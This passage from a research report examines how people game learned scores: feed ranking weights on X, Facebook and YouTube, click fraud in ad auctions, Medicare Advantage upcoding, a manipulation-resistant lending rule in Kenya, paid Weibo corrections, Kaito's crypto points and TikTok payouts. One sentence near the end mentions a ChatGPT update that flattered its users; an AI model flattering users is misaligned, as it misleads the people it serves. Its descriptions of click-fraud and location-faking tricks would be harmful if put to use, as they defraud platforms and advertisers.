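| Promoted by the ranking | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
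| Replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

In a preregistered repeat of the study, the correlation for promoted posts was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The mismatch is therefore well supported for Democrats, but the Republican correlation is close to zero and its sign is uncertain.

Likes and reposts agreed with people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates this finding when it reports that users engage more with content they disagree with, since none of the table's results for likes and reposts fit that claim. Epstein and colleagues suggest, more narrowly, that people reply to posts that offend them, that X gives predicted replies a large weight, and that the model then serves more such posts. They say that nobody has yet tested this loop causally. Their evidence on replies is also limited. They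 had 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and if the 6.8 per cent of engagement that they describe as replies refers to these, only about 65 were replies.

Accounts differ on how much weight Twitter's algorithm gave replies. Epstein and colleagues put it at up to 27 times that of a like, based on code that Twitter released in 2023. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, values a reply at 27 retweets and a like at half a retweet, which makes a reply worth 54 likes. Twitter updated the file soon after releasing it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us*. This may explain the difference. Under the August 2026 weights, a reply is worth ten likes.

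Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait (posts that provoke anger to gain attention). He said that the month before, X had given the predictor a 15-fold boost for friends' posts, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. The boost looks smaller in the code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other, which multiplies the weight by four.

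In the earlier example, this would raise the travel advice's score from 0.077 to 0.227 if a friend had posted it, well above the 0.103 for a stranger's insult. But a friend's insult would rise to 0.70. The remedy works only if friends provoke each other less than strangers do, and Bier gave no data on how well it has worked.

### How posters adapt

NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reports that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist who read the 2023 code, thought its emphasis on replies was very similar to a formula Facebook had used. In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and relatives over passive reading and watching. According to internal documents the Wall Street Journal described in September 2021, a like earned a post 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment up to 30.

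Those documents contain some of the most direct evidence that posters respond to a score. Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts now did best and that his staff felt pressure to produce worse material. A Polish political party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 per cent negative, and blamed the new ranking. Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation, abuse and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. The company replied that society's divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed and that a ranking change was not their source.

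Facebook's reply addresses a broader claim than the one the documents support, since a ranking can make a party more negative even if it does little to divide the country. Still, the publishers and parties had reasons to blame Facebook for what they posted, and nobody compared them with similar organisations that the change hadn't affected.

The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook's data scientists had found angry reactions to be especially common on misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook had gradually reduced the weight of the angry reaction, setting it to zero in September 2020. Its staff then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, while their activity did not fall. This is evidence about selection, because changing the weight can immediately change what the feed shows, before anyone learns to write differently.

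Posters can adapt without knowing the formula. Chan and colleagues cite work by Gurjar and others, which found that users who suddenly became popular began to post more often, and that their posts came to resemble the ones that had brought them attention. The work was observational, but it fits the earlier point that people also search blindly, by repeating whatever did well.

Publishing a ranking formula makes it easier to find ways to game it. The Knight First Amendment Institute named gaming as a potential risk when Twitter released its code in 2023. About a week after X published its weights in August 2026, Social Media Today was telling brands that the best way to gain reach was to get people to share links to their posts. Copying a link for a friend may well be a sign of a good post, but it becomes a weaker sign once marketers ask their followers to do it. X's model would still have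 to predict the copying for each viewer, so such a campaign would work only to the extent that it changed the data the model learns from.

### How users adapt

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Moving from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effects, so the result may not hold for other platforms.

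Posters could not tell which of their readers were in which group, so they had no reason to write differently for either. The experiment therefore leaves out most of the ways posters would adapt if the whole platform changed. It measures the combined effect of readers seeing different posts and changing their habits as a result. It also doesn't show whether the new opinions were better or worse for the people who held them. A shift in opinion shows that the feed influenced users, but a feed they valued highly could have influenced them too.

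Changes in users also affect the score. If a person has seen many provocative posts and replied to some of them, the model uses that history to predict more replies to provocation. Users can try to counter this by marking posts "not interested", and the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high weight Twitter gave this feedback in 2023. But Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people often struggled to get recommendations that matched their stated preferences, even with such controls.

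### YouTube's successive metrics

YouTube replaced its main ranking signal, whereas Facebook mostly adjusted weights. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, described the changes in a September 2021 company post. Early recommendations relied on clicks, but people also click on videos with misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 YouTube switched to watch time, reasoning that deceived viewers soon stop watching. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent, but the company kept the change.

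Ranking by watch time deals with misleading thumbnails, but it can reward videos that people spend hours on and later regret watching. It also gives creators a reason to pad their videos, as in the earlier examples.

YouTube then began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued". Few viewers answer, so the company trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and tests it on held-back answers. These predictions are a learned quality score. The held-back answers come only from people who chose to respond, about videos selected by the recommendation system, and a rating given soon after watching may miss later regret. Goodrow's post doesn't cover how far video creators have learned to raise predicted satisfaction without satisfying viewers.

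### Ranking by stated preferences

Milli and colleagues used their survey to test a different ranking target. From the tweets they had collected for each user, they selected the ones the user said they most wanted to see. These tweets contained less anger, partisanship and hostility towards opponents than those in the engagement feed. More of them may also have agreed with the user's side, so this ranking could reinforce existing views.

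The comparison was exploratory, and it used the participants' actual answers. A platform would have to predict millions of answers that users never give, and prediction errors could erase some of the improvement. Posters also had no chance to adapt to the new ranking.

Platforms have tried predictions of this kind on live users. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms discussed signals other than engagement. The experts agreed that many platforms already predict answers to questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in ranking. They also agreed that the answers usually correlate with measures of harmful content, and that using them can improve retention, the share of users who keep coming back. Their account is valuable because outsiders can rarely run such tests, but the paper only summarizes what they said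 and gives no effect sizes.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people want in the moment with recommendations based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their in-the-moment preferences, and enjoyed them more. After recommendations based on their ideal preferences, they felt they had spent their time better and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A company that compared the two systems by counting clicks would therefore pick the one that users valued less afterwards. However, these results are mostly self-reported feelings and intentions, and people who say they will return may not do so.

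Another approach lets users set the weights. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a model estimated which basic values each post expressed, and users chose how much each value should count. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that reflected the values they wanted and differed substantially from their engagement-based feeds. The experiments don't show what posters would do once they knew that a post needed to sound caring or traditional to reach certain readers. Posters may find it easy to raise a post's score for caring through wording alone. The X study's team has built a browser extension that ranks posts by users' stated values, and according to Stanford HAI, Epstein warns that it could do little more than echo personal tastes.

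Scoring posts one at a time also limits what any of these systems can achieve. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished news that draws engagement from news that an ideal feed should put first. When they arranged feeds for invented users, they considered the balance of perspectives across the whole feed. A fifth article from one side may be as good as the first four and still make the feed worse. X penalises posts that resemble others in the same feed, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, but two articles can take the same side while differing greatly in wording and subject.

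### What engagement data are good for

Platforms have good reasons to rely on engagement. Every visit produces engagement data, but few people answer surveys, and Milli and colleagues note that this shortage of answers makes stated preferences harder to predict. They also point out that economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than survey answers, which may not predict what people do and may reflect what respondents think the researcher wants to hear. The likes and reposts in Epstein and colleagues' study carried information about users' values, which a platform would lose if it dropped all engagement data because replies are misleading.

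Dropping engagement as a ranking signal can also reduce how much people use a platform. Milli and colleagues cite randomised experiments at Twitter in which people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed than with a chronological one, and the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues had a similar result. But a chronological feed doesn't predict anything, so these experiments overstate how much use a platform would lose by predicting something better than engagement. When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, activity did not fall. YouTube lost views when it stopped relying on clicks, but some of those views came from people whom a thumbnail had misled.

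## Field evidence from payments scaled by an estimated score

In search advertising and American health insurance, a fitted score is part of the payment formula, so one can often calculate how much money an error costs. A feed's score affects a poster's income only through the attention it brings.

### Quality-weighted ad auctions

A search engine that charges advertisers only for clicks earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks, however high the bid. In the textbook auction, it therefore estimates each ad's *click-through rate*, the probability that someone who sees the ad will click it, and ranks ads by bid times estimated rate. For each click, the winner pays the runner-up's bid times the runner-up's estimated rate, divided by the winner's own estimated rate.

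Suppose advertiser A bids $2.00 per click and has an estimated click rate of 0.10, while B bids $3.00 and has an estimated click rate of 0.05. Bid times rate is 0.20 for A and 0.15 for B, so A wins and pays 0.15 / 0.10 = $1.50 per click. If A inflates its estimated rate to 0.15, its price falls to $1.00. If people still click on A's ad only 10 per cent of the time, the search engine's income falls from 15 cents to 10 cents per *impression* (one display of the ad).

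B can win by inflating its estimated rate to 0.07, which would give it a product of 0.21 and a price of $2.86 per click, still below its bid. The search engine would then show an ad that half as many people want to click.

An advertiser can raise its estimated click-through rate by clicking on its own ad, although it pays for each click. Rivals may also click on the ad to run up the advertiser's bill, which is one kind of *click fraud*. A fake click costs the advertiser money at once, but it also raises the estimated rate, which makes later clicks cheaper. *Click Fraud Resistant Methods for Learning Click-Through Rates* (Immorlica, Jain and colleagues, 2005) looks for ways of estimating the rate that make these two effects cancel.

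The simplest such estimate is one divided by the number of impressions since the previous click. If the runner-up's product is 0.15, a click after ten impressions costs 0.15 × 10 = $1.50. If a rival adds a fake click at the fifth impression, each of the two clicks costs 0.15 × 5 = $0.75. The total is still $1.50, because the advertiser pays 15 cents per impression regardless of when the clicks occur.

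Immorlica and colleagues prove a similar result for weighted averages over many past clicks, provided that an impression's weight depends only on how many clicks have come since and shrinks fast enough as that number grows. Even a fraudster who knows the whole sequence of clicks in advance can then raise the average payment per impression only by an amount that tends to zero as impressions accumulate. Fake impressions still cost the advertiser money, but a fraudster needs many of them. If a click costs $1 and the click-through rate is 1 per cent, running up a bill of $1 million takes 100 million fake impressions instead of a million fake clicks.

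Another natural estimate, the share of the last l impressions that drew a click, doesn't have this protection. The fraudster can divide the impressions into blocks of l, click on every fake impression in one block and on none in the next. The estimate lags behind, so many of the clicks come while it is still low and the price is high. If ε is the share of impressions that are fake, λ is the genuine click rate and α = ε / ((1 − ε)λ), the average payment per impression is multiplied by about

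(1/2 + 1/α) × ln(1 + α).

When one impression in ten is fake, this raises the payment by about 5 per cent if the genuine rate is 10 per cent, and by about 47 per cent if it is 1 per cent. With long enough windows, both kinds of estimate come close to the true rate on honest data, so an accuracy test would not show which is safer.

The same idea helps where advertisers pay per sale and report their own sales. An advertiser who hides a sale avoids one payment, but the next reported sale comes after more impressions and costs correspondingly more.

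These results are theorems about a simplified auction, not measurements of fraud. They assume that there is a single ad slot and that the winner and the runner-up's product stay the same, so they don't cover B inflating its rate to overtake A.

Current auctions also differ from the textbook form. Google says its ad ranking considers the ad's relevance and the page it leads to, and applies minimum thresholds. Meta says it multiplies the bid by an estimated action rate, then adds a measure of ad quality. Platforms also predict clicks from the user, the search and the ad's wording, and many advertisers let the platform's software set their bids. A few fake clicks probably matter less in such a system, but an advertiser can still search for wording that the model overrates.

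Unlike with most quality scores, the platform can soon check a predicted click rate against actual clicks. If the model overrates an ad, the platform sees fewer clicks than predicted. But a misleading ad can draw plenty of real clicks, as misleading thumbnails can on YouTube.

### Risk scores in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme, mainly for people over 65. Its members can choose a private plan through Medicare Advantage. For each member, the government pays the insurer a base amount multiplied by a *risk score*, which comes from a regression that predicts a person's medical costs from diagnoses and other characteristics. If the base is $1,000 a month, the insurer receives $1,300 a month for a member with a score of 1.3.

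The risk score estimates cost, not quality, but it is relevant here because it multiplies large payments and because researchers have measured its gaming better than they have for any quality score. Medicare has a good reason to use it. Without it, insurers would design plans that attract only members who are cheap to cover, as the economist Michael Geruso explains in UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015).

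The insurers supply the diagnoses, and each additional one can raise the payment. For instance, a plan receives more for a diabetic patient who also has congestive heart failure. In traditional Medicare, which pays doctors and hospitals for each service, diagnoses don't affect most payments. Recording more diagnoses, or more severe ones, to raise payments is called *upcoding*, although the term has several meanings. *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* (Dowd, 2025) distinguishes reporting conditions the patient never had, which is fraud, from recording additional conditions the patient does have, which the rules allow.

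Comparing the average scores of the two groups would not isolate upcoding, because different people choose private plans. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoid this problem by looking at the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county. If some people move from traditional Medicare to private plans and nobody's health changes, the county's average should stay the same unless the plans code differently. Suppose plans give the same person a score that is higher by a proportion d, and a share m of the county's members have joined them. If a typical person joins, the county's average score is

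average under traditional Medicare × (1 + d × m).

If the share rises from 20 to 30 per cent and the average score rises from 1.02 to 1.03, d is 0.10, so plans score people 10 per cent higher.

Geruso and Layton find that private plans generate scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than the same members would have had in traditional Medicare. UT Austin reports that the estimates are highest for the most integrated insurers, such as those owned by physicians. This makes sense because these insurers have more influence over the doctors who record the diagnoses.

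The estimate could be wrong if people's health changed in the same counties and at the same time as private plans grew. It also doesn't measure how many of the extra diagnoses were genuine.

The latest official estimate comes from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) projects that scores in private plans will be about 10 per cent higher in 2026 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. The law requires Medicare to offset this by reducing the plans' scores by at least 5.9 per cent, which leaves a gap of about 4 per cent (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04). MedPAC expects that gap to account for $22 billion of the $615 billion in total payments.

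*Favourable selection* adds an even larger sum. People who cost less than their risk score predicts tend to join private plans, and MedPAC estimates that this will add $57 billion. Selection increases the error without changing any diagnosis. Coding and selection together add $79 billion, but MedPAC estimates that without these two effects the plans would have cost Medicare $3 billion less than traditional coverage, so the extra spending is $76 billion.

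The 5.9 per cent reduction works badly because it is the same for every plan. A plan whose coding raises its scores by 20 per cent keeps an advantage of about 13 per cent after the cut, while a plan that codes like traditional Medicare loses 5.9 per cent. MedPAC estimates that in 2024 eight insurers had average scores more than 20 per cent above the traditional Medicare level, while 16 per cent of members were in plans that coded less intensively than the reduction allows for. Plans that code heavily can afford extra benefits and attract members from competitors that code less. Hennessy and Goodhart's simple remedy of subtracting the average inflation would work only if all insurers inflated their scores equally, which they clearly don't.

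### Whether fuller coding is more accurate

Not everyone accepts MedPAC's figures. In *MedPAC*, written for the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) cites an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare, which puts the difference in coding at only 1.5 to 2 per cent. *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* (Becker's) also reports that these officials published their own estimates. The size of the disagreement depends on whether the officials' figure is comparable with MedPAC's 10 per cent before the statutory reduction or its 4 per cent after it. The USC Schaeffer Center describes an advocacy campaign to discredit MedPAC's findings, but critics' motives don't show which estimate is right.

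A different defence is that private plans record illnesses more completely, so their higher scores are more accurate. MedPAC accepts that this explains some of the gap, because doctors in traditional Medicare may not report every diagnosis. It lists fraud as another cause and says it often can't separate the causes with the available data.

However, even honest coding can make the score too high if the model was trained on incomplete records. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 people have a condition that adds $3,000 to each one's annual costs, or $600,000 in total. Doctors in traditional Medicare record it for only a random 100 of them. The other 900 people include the 100 whose condition wasn't recorded, so their average extra cost is $333. A regression on these records therefore adds $333 for everybody and another $2,667 for each recorded case.

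Now suppose that a private plan covers 1,000 similar people and correctly records all 200 cases. The model predicts extra costs of

1,000 × $333 + 200 × $2,667 = about $867,000.

The plan's members still cost an extra $600,000, so the payment is about $267,000 too high even though every diagnosis is true. The more accurate records make the prediction less accurate because the model's weights already allow for cases that doctors failed to record. Recording these cases just to raise the payment would be gaming as defined here, though it would not be fraud.

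Refitting the model to the plan's complete records would correct the error in this example. In practice, plans differ widely in how intensively they code, so no single set of weights would suit them all. Fuller records might also improve care, a benefit that a comparison of payments leaves out.

Geruso recommends giving less weight in the payment formula to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate. Medicare moved in this direction between 2024 and 2026, when it phased in a new risk model designed to reduce differences in coding. MedPAC estimates that this lowered the excess by 2.9 percentage points in each year of the phase-in. The excess was about 14 per cent in 2024, so the next two steps alone should have brought it to about 8 per cent. It is instead projected to be about 10 per cent in 2026, which suggests that coding continued to intensify under the new model, though more slowly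 than before.

Medicare can also pay these plans more if they have high star ratings for quality. The extra payments total about $16 billion in 2026, and 64 per cent of members are in plans that qualify. MedPAC considers the ratings inadequate for judging the care that members can expect. These payments are closer to this report's subject, but gaming is harder to measure here because nobody has a comparison like the one between the same person's scores under two payment systems.

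### A manipulation-resistant rule in Kenya

Some lenders in Kenya decide whether to offer small loans with a model that scores applicants on how they use their phones. An applicant who learns which habits raise the score can adopt them without becoming more able to repay. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested a remedy for such gaming in a field experiment. They paid participants according to rules that predicted personal characteristics from phone use, and compared ordinary learned rules with rules designed to account for manipulation.

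Their method needs an estimate of how hard each habit is to change. Researchers can get one by offering people money to change a habit and observing how much they do. Suppose a rule gives a set of weights β to a person's habits x, and C describes how costly it is for that person to change each one. With quadratic costs and a payment equal to the prediction, the person's habits become

x + C⁻¹β.

The method then chooses the weights that best fit these altered habits. Hennessy and Goodhart suggest doing this when costs are known, but here the costs can also differ from person to person and habit to habit.

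For example, suppose a rule predicts income from the number of text messages a person sends and the number of people they call. Each count equals income plus independent noise, with everything scaled so that income and each noise term have a variance of 1. The best ordinary rule gives each count a weight of 0.33 and has an average squared error of 0.33.

Now suppose people can inflate their texts but not their calls. For each unit of weight on texts, inflation varies between people with a standard deviation of 3 and is unrelated to their income. If the rule keeps its old weights and corrects for the average inflation, its error rises to 0.44. The best rule that allows for the response lowers the weight on texts to 0.21 and raises the weight on calls to 0.39, which reduces the error to 0.37. Dropping texts would give an error of 0.50, which is worse than keeping the old weights. So a feature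 that people can game may still be worth keeping with a smaller weight.

In the experiment, the manipulation-resistant rules predicted better than the standard ones when people had an incentive to game them. Björkegren and colleagues designed their method to work even when people know the whole rule. A lender could therefore explain its decisions to applicants without making the score useless, though the score would probably lose some accuracy.

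This is the most direct field test of the theory on flatter scores, because the researchers controlled the payment rule and could observe the behaviour it produced. Sending more texts for money hardly changes a person's income, so the researchers could attribute the extra texts to gaming. They also estimated how hard each habit is to change, and the main uncertainty is how well those estimates would hold up over time. If somebody writes an app that sends texts automatically, a habit that was hard to change becomes easy to change, and the lender must redo the estimates.

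### Paid corrections on Weibo

Weibo, a large Chinese social network, lets users attach corrections or missing context to other people's posts. Its staff review these annotations before they appear. In May 2025 it began paying between 5 and 50 yuan (roughly $0.70 to $7) for each approved annotation. The amount depends on how misleading the original post is, how widely it has spread, and how timely and useful the annotation is. The annotator can also receive advertising income that the misleading post has earned.

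The published rules don't give a formula or mention a fitted model, so this is not a confirmed case of a learned score that multiplies pay. It still shows what can happen when a platform starts paying for work based on its estimated value.

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation*, compared the 90 days before the change with the 90 days after it. They fitted a statistical model to the earlier period that accounted for trend, day of the week and carry-over from one day to the next, and used it to project what would have happened without payment. The table gives daily averages and the 90 per cent range for the difference between the actual and projected figures.

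| Measure | Before | After | Projected without pay | Range for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active contributors | 12.4 | 37.7 | 22.1 | +35% to +118% |
| Annotations | 17.0 | 76.6 | 32.0 | +85% to +220% |
| Quality (1 to 5) | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.52 | −0.24 to +0.24 |
| Annotations on display | 2.3 | 5.5 | 6.6 | −38% to +19% |
| Engagement per annotation (log scale) | 1.73 | 1.28 | 2.73 | −1.90 to −1.00 |

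The number of annotations more than quadrupled, to about 2.4 times the projected level. The effect on volume is convincing because the jump came immediately. Lin and colleagues also repeated the analysis with 19 invented earlier start dates, and none produced as large a rise. The number of active contributors also jumped but then declined.

However, the data probably cover only a small part of the system. In its announcement, Weibo said it was receiving about 200 annotations a day, but the sample contains only 17 a day for the preceding three months. The researchers found annotations through a hashtag and similar markers. If payment also made people more likely to use the hashtag, the sample would exaggerate the rise.

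Quality had been rising before the change, and the analysis assumes it would have kept rising at the same rate. Average quality did not measurably fall below that projection, but the uncertainty range includes a drop of about a quarter of a point. The quality figures come from a small language model, Qwen3-4B, which scored each annotation on relevance, evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency. On 150 annotations that people had also graded, its overall scores correlated with theirs at 0.57. The correlation was only 0.21 for relevance, so the model could easily miss annotations that read well but don't address the post.

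One advantage of this score was that it didn't affect anyone's pay, so contributors had no reason to game it. Weibo also discourages some obvious forms of gaming by paying for at most three annotations per account each day and only for the first approved annotation on any post. Users nonetheless complained about low-effort and copied annotations, and some worried that the rewards would encourage misleading ones. Lin and colleagues could not measure how common such annotations were. They also struggled to recruit people who had used annotations abusively, so their 15 interviews provide little evidence about deliberate gaming.

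The extra work did not clearly lead to more corrections that readers could see. The number of annotations on display rose at first and then declined, and their share of all annotations fell from about 14 per cent to 7 per cent. Perhaps the new annotations were worse, more of them concerned the same posts, or the reviewers could not keep up. The data don't include the reviewers' decisions, so one can't tell which explanation is right.

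Display is also an imperfect measure of success. The researchers checked whether an annotation was visible when they collected the data, not when readers first saw the post. For about a third of the annotations in the study, the original post was no longer accessible. If an author deletes a false post because of an annotation, the annotation has worked but does not count as displayed.

The fall in engagement needs similar caution. Converted from the log scale, the figures are about five likes, comments and reposts per annotation before payment and about three after it, compared with a projection of about fourteen without payment. Most of the estimated loss therefore comes from assuming that a steep rise would have continued for another three months. More annotations may also have competed for the same readers, so engagement per annotation could have fallen even if each one was just as useful.

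### What the different designs can identify

A randomised experiment like the Kenyan one assigns people to rules at random, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance shows an effect of the rule itself. But the experiment measures this effect only for its own participants, payments and period. Participants have less reason to develop new tricks than an insurer that can earn billions of dollars over many years, and there is no time for a consulting industry to develop around the rule.

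Geruso and Layton's data come from a system where insurers had the money and time to adapt. Their estimate depends on the assumption that people's underlying health did not change along with enrolment in private plans, and data from more counties could not prove this. But they could estimate how much a score inflates in a large, established market, which the Kenyan experiment could not do.

The Weibo study has a weaker basis for comparison because payment began for everyone at once. A publicity campaign or major news story in the same week could also have increased the number of annotations. Such events can't easily explain a sudden, large jump, but a slow decline in engagement could have many causes. The tests with invented start dates help little here because they measure how unusual a change was, not what caused it.

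Paying a random half of the contributors on Weibo would still exaggerate how much payment adds to the total. Only the first approved annotation on a post earns money, so paid contributors would hurry to take the best cases and leave fewer for the unpaid ones. A better experiment would randomise which posts are eligible for payment and ask independent graders to judge the annotations, although contributors might move from unpaid posts to paid ones.

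## Case reports from paid posting and a released chatbot

Because Weibo's annotators began earning money on a known date, researchers could count annotations before and after it. Outsiders often know much less about a score that went wrong and have to rely on company statements, news reports and investigations. Examples include a points scheme for crypto posts, TikTok's payments to video makers and a ChatGPT update that flattered its users.

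### Kaito's points for posts

Kaito uses language models to search and summarise online discussion of cryptocurrencies. Its Yaps programme awarded people points for posting about cryptocurrencies on X. According to BitMart Research's *Overview of All Gameplay on Kaito Platform* (2025), the points counted towards weekly token payments, eligibility for future token giveaways and places on public leaderboards.

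Some crypto projects offered prizes through their own leaderboards. Huma Finance, for example, offered tokens worth about $2.3 million over three seasons, and only the top 500 posters qualified in the first season. If each season paid a third of the total and the 500 shared it equally, each would receive about $1,500 and the poster in 501st place would get nothing. A slightly higher score near the cut-off could therefore be worth a lot, and posting requires only time.

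Kaito scored posts using both engagement and machine judgement. According to BitMart Research, which cites Kaito's FAQ, the score depended on how often a person posted, how much interaction the posts got, and whether language models rated them as original, informative and relevant to crypto. Comments and quotes from influential crypto accounts counted heavily. Lumiterra, a project with its own Kaito leaderboard, told participants that Kaito weighted engagement by reputation and that a post with too little eligible engagement might earn no points.

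The minimum works as a gate, and the reputation weights should make it harder to profit from many fake accounts. But neither description gives the weights or shows whether Kaito multiplied judged quality by engagement or added the two.

People tried to game Yaps before anyone knew whether the points would be worth money. Blockworks' *Yap-to-earn takes over Twitter* quotes a trader who claimed that posts earned more points if influential followers engaged with them. A few accounts also claimed to have earned hundreds of Yaps by posting the word "reply" over and over. Blockworks asked Kaito about this but did not confirm that the trick had worked. If it did, either engagement outweighed the language model's score or the model scored meaningless posts too highly.

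BitMart Research reports that in the spring of 2025, an account with fewer than 1,000 followers reached the top fifty on the leaderboard for a project called Sei. Over about a month, the account had published some 20 posts with its own ideas and images, and more than 500 replies, most of them meaningless. BitMart Research credits the posts and concludes that small accounts can succeed through quality. But the replies could explain the rank just as well, and we could only tell which did from Kaito's records of the points for each post.

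In July 2025 Kaito's founder, Yu Hu, admitted that the leaderboard had "swayed too far into allowing noise and farming", as blocmates' *Kaito AI Just Declared War on Bots and Low-Effort Content* (2025) reports. Farming means mass-producing posts to collect points. Kaito introduced a minimum reputation for leaderboard places, separate leaderboards for different categories, rewards for reaching milestones, and penalties for misinformation and manipulation. Reputation depended on a person's existing Yaps, influential followers and general presence on X, so someone who had already farmed a lot of points had an advantage over an honest newcomer. Some users worried that the new thresholds would drive away smaller accounts.

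On 15 January 2026, X banned apps that pay people for posting on it and cut off their API access. The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, blamed the apps for a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". He expected X to improve once the bots' owners noticed the payments had stopped.

Kaito then announced the end of Yaps and its paid leaderboards. Its replacement, Kaito Studio, lets brands choose creators who meet set criteria. *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform* (Spirkovski) reports that Hu said he made the decision after talks with X and no longer thought a scheme open to everyone could work. A brand that picks its own creators can reject an account for reasons that no score captures, but it would struggle to assess all 157,000 members of the Kaito Yappers community on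 X this way.

Hu said that Kaito had spent a year trying tighter eligibility, higher thresholds and different incentives, but that spam had largely persisted across crypto. He blamed not only Kaito's score but also changes to X's algorithm and rival schemes that had launched with lower thresholds or none.

The point about rivals is plausible. A farmer who fails Kaito's threshold can write the same kind of post for a laxer scheme, and people on X see the spam either way. Kaito's stricter rules could therefore have improved its leaderboard without improving X. But Hu's statement has no figures to test this, and both he and Bier had an interest in blaming someone else's system. X also pays people for popular posts (Sherwood News, *TikTok — like Meta and X — is also paying users*), and blocmates names those payments and AI tools as causes of the farming on Kaito.

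Spirkovski also cites Ki Young Ju, the head of the data company CryptoQuant, who reported 7.75 million crypto posts by bots on 9 January, a rise of 1,224 per cent. CryptoQuant attributed the rise to apps that pay for posts. The figure is weak evidence about Kaito, because Spirkovski doesn't explain how CryptoQuant identified bots, what period it compared against or how many of the posts were meant to earn Yaps. Kaito had also been rewarding posts for about a year by then, so the existence of rewards alone can't explain a sudden one-day jump.

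### TikTok's payments per view

TikTok's Creator Rewards Program comes closer to a base reward multiplied by a score. TikTok calculates a video's earnings from its *qualified views* and its *RPM*, the average payment per 1,000 qualified views:

payment = (qualified views / 1,000) × RPM.

This formula alone proves little, because any payment equals the number of views times the average payment per view. RPM works as a multiplier because, according to TikTok, it depends on things other than the number of views, such as how long people watch.

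TikTok's *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program* (2024) lists four main factors. *Originality* means good material that is the creator's own and shows a point of view. *Play duration* combines watch time with the share of viewers who finish. *Search value* is higher for videos on popular search topics, and *audience engagement* covers likes, comments and shares. Creators also earn more if their audience watches ads for longer. The Blog Herald's *TikTok's Creator Rewards Program and YouTube's new watch-hour wall* (2026) listed the same four factors in September 2026.

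Some of these rules make crude gaming harder. Padding may increase a video's watch time but makes viewers less likely to finish. Qualified views exclude paid and fraudulent views, views by people who disliked the video, and views of less than five seconds. Other rules create sharp thresholds. Only videos longer than a minute earn anything, so a creator has a strong reason to stretch a video from 55 seconds to 61. A creator needs 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days to join.

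TikTok doesn't publish weights for the factors or explain how it measures originality. Its explanation of RPM doesn't list originality as a separate factor, though it advises creators to make original videos. It is therefore unclear whether originality raises the payment gradually or mainly decides which videos can earn at all. It is also unclear how much of RPM comes from a model fitted to data.

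The explanation of RPM does include location, the creator's and the viewers'. Location doesn't measure a video's quality, and people can fake it. Indicator's *TikTok's rewards program has incentivized a thriving marketplace for US accounts* describes Brazilians who teach their followers to target richer countries with VPNs (services that hide a user's real location), digital phones and foreign tax numbers. WhatsApp groups sell American accounts at a premium, along with the documents needed to collect the money. Like other exploits with a fixed cost, a bought account is worth most to creators with large audiences.

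Other makers have exploited TikTok's video recommendations. Maldita.es' *TikTok is financing polarization in Europe and elsewhere* (2026) tracked 550 accounts that posted more than 5,800 false, AI-generated videos of political protests in 18 countries. The videos had over 89 million views. Some accounts posted emotional falsehoods about every candidate in the same election, which suggests that their owners cared more about money than politics. Some had started with videos of babies or psychics and switched to political videos when those brought more followers, much as best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring output.

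The owners wanted 10,000 followers so that they could join the rewards programme or sell the account. Some accounts reached that number within a week. This route therefore depended on the recommendation system and the entry requirement at least as much as on the four payout factors. Fake videos about current events may also have gained search value, but Maldita.es doesn't measure that.

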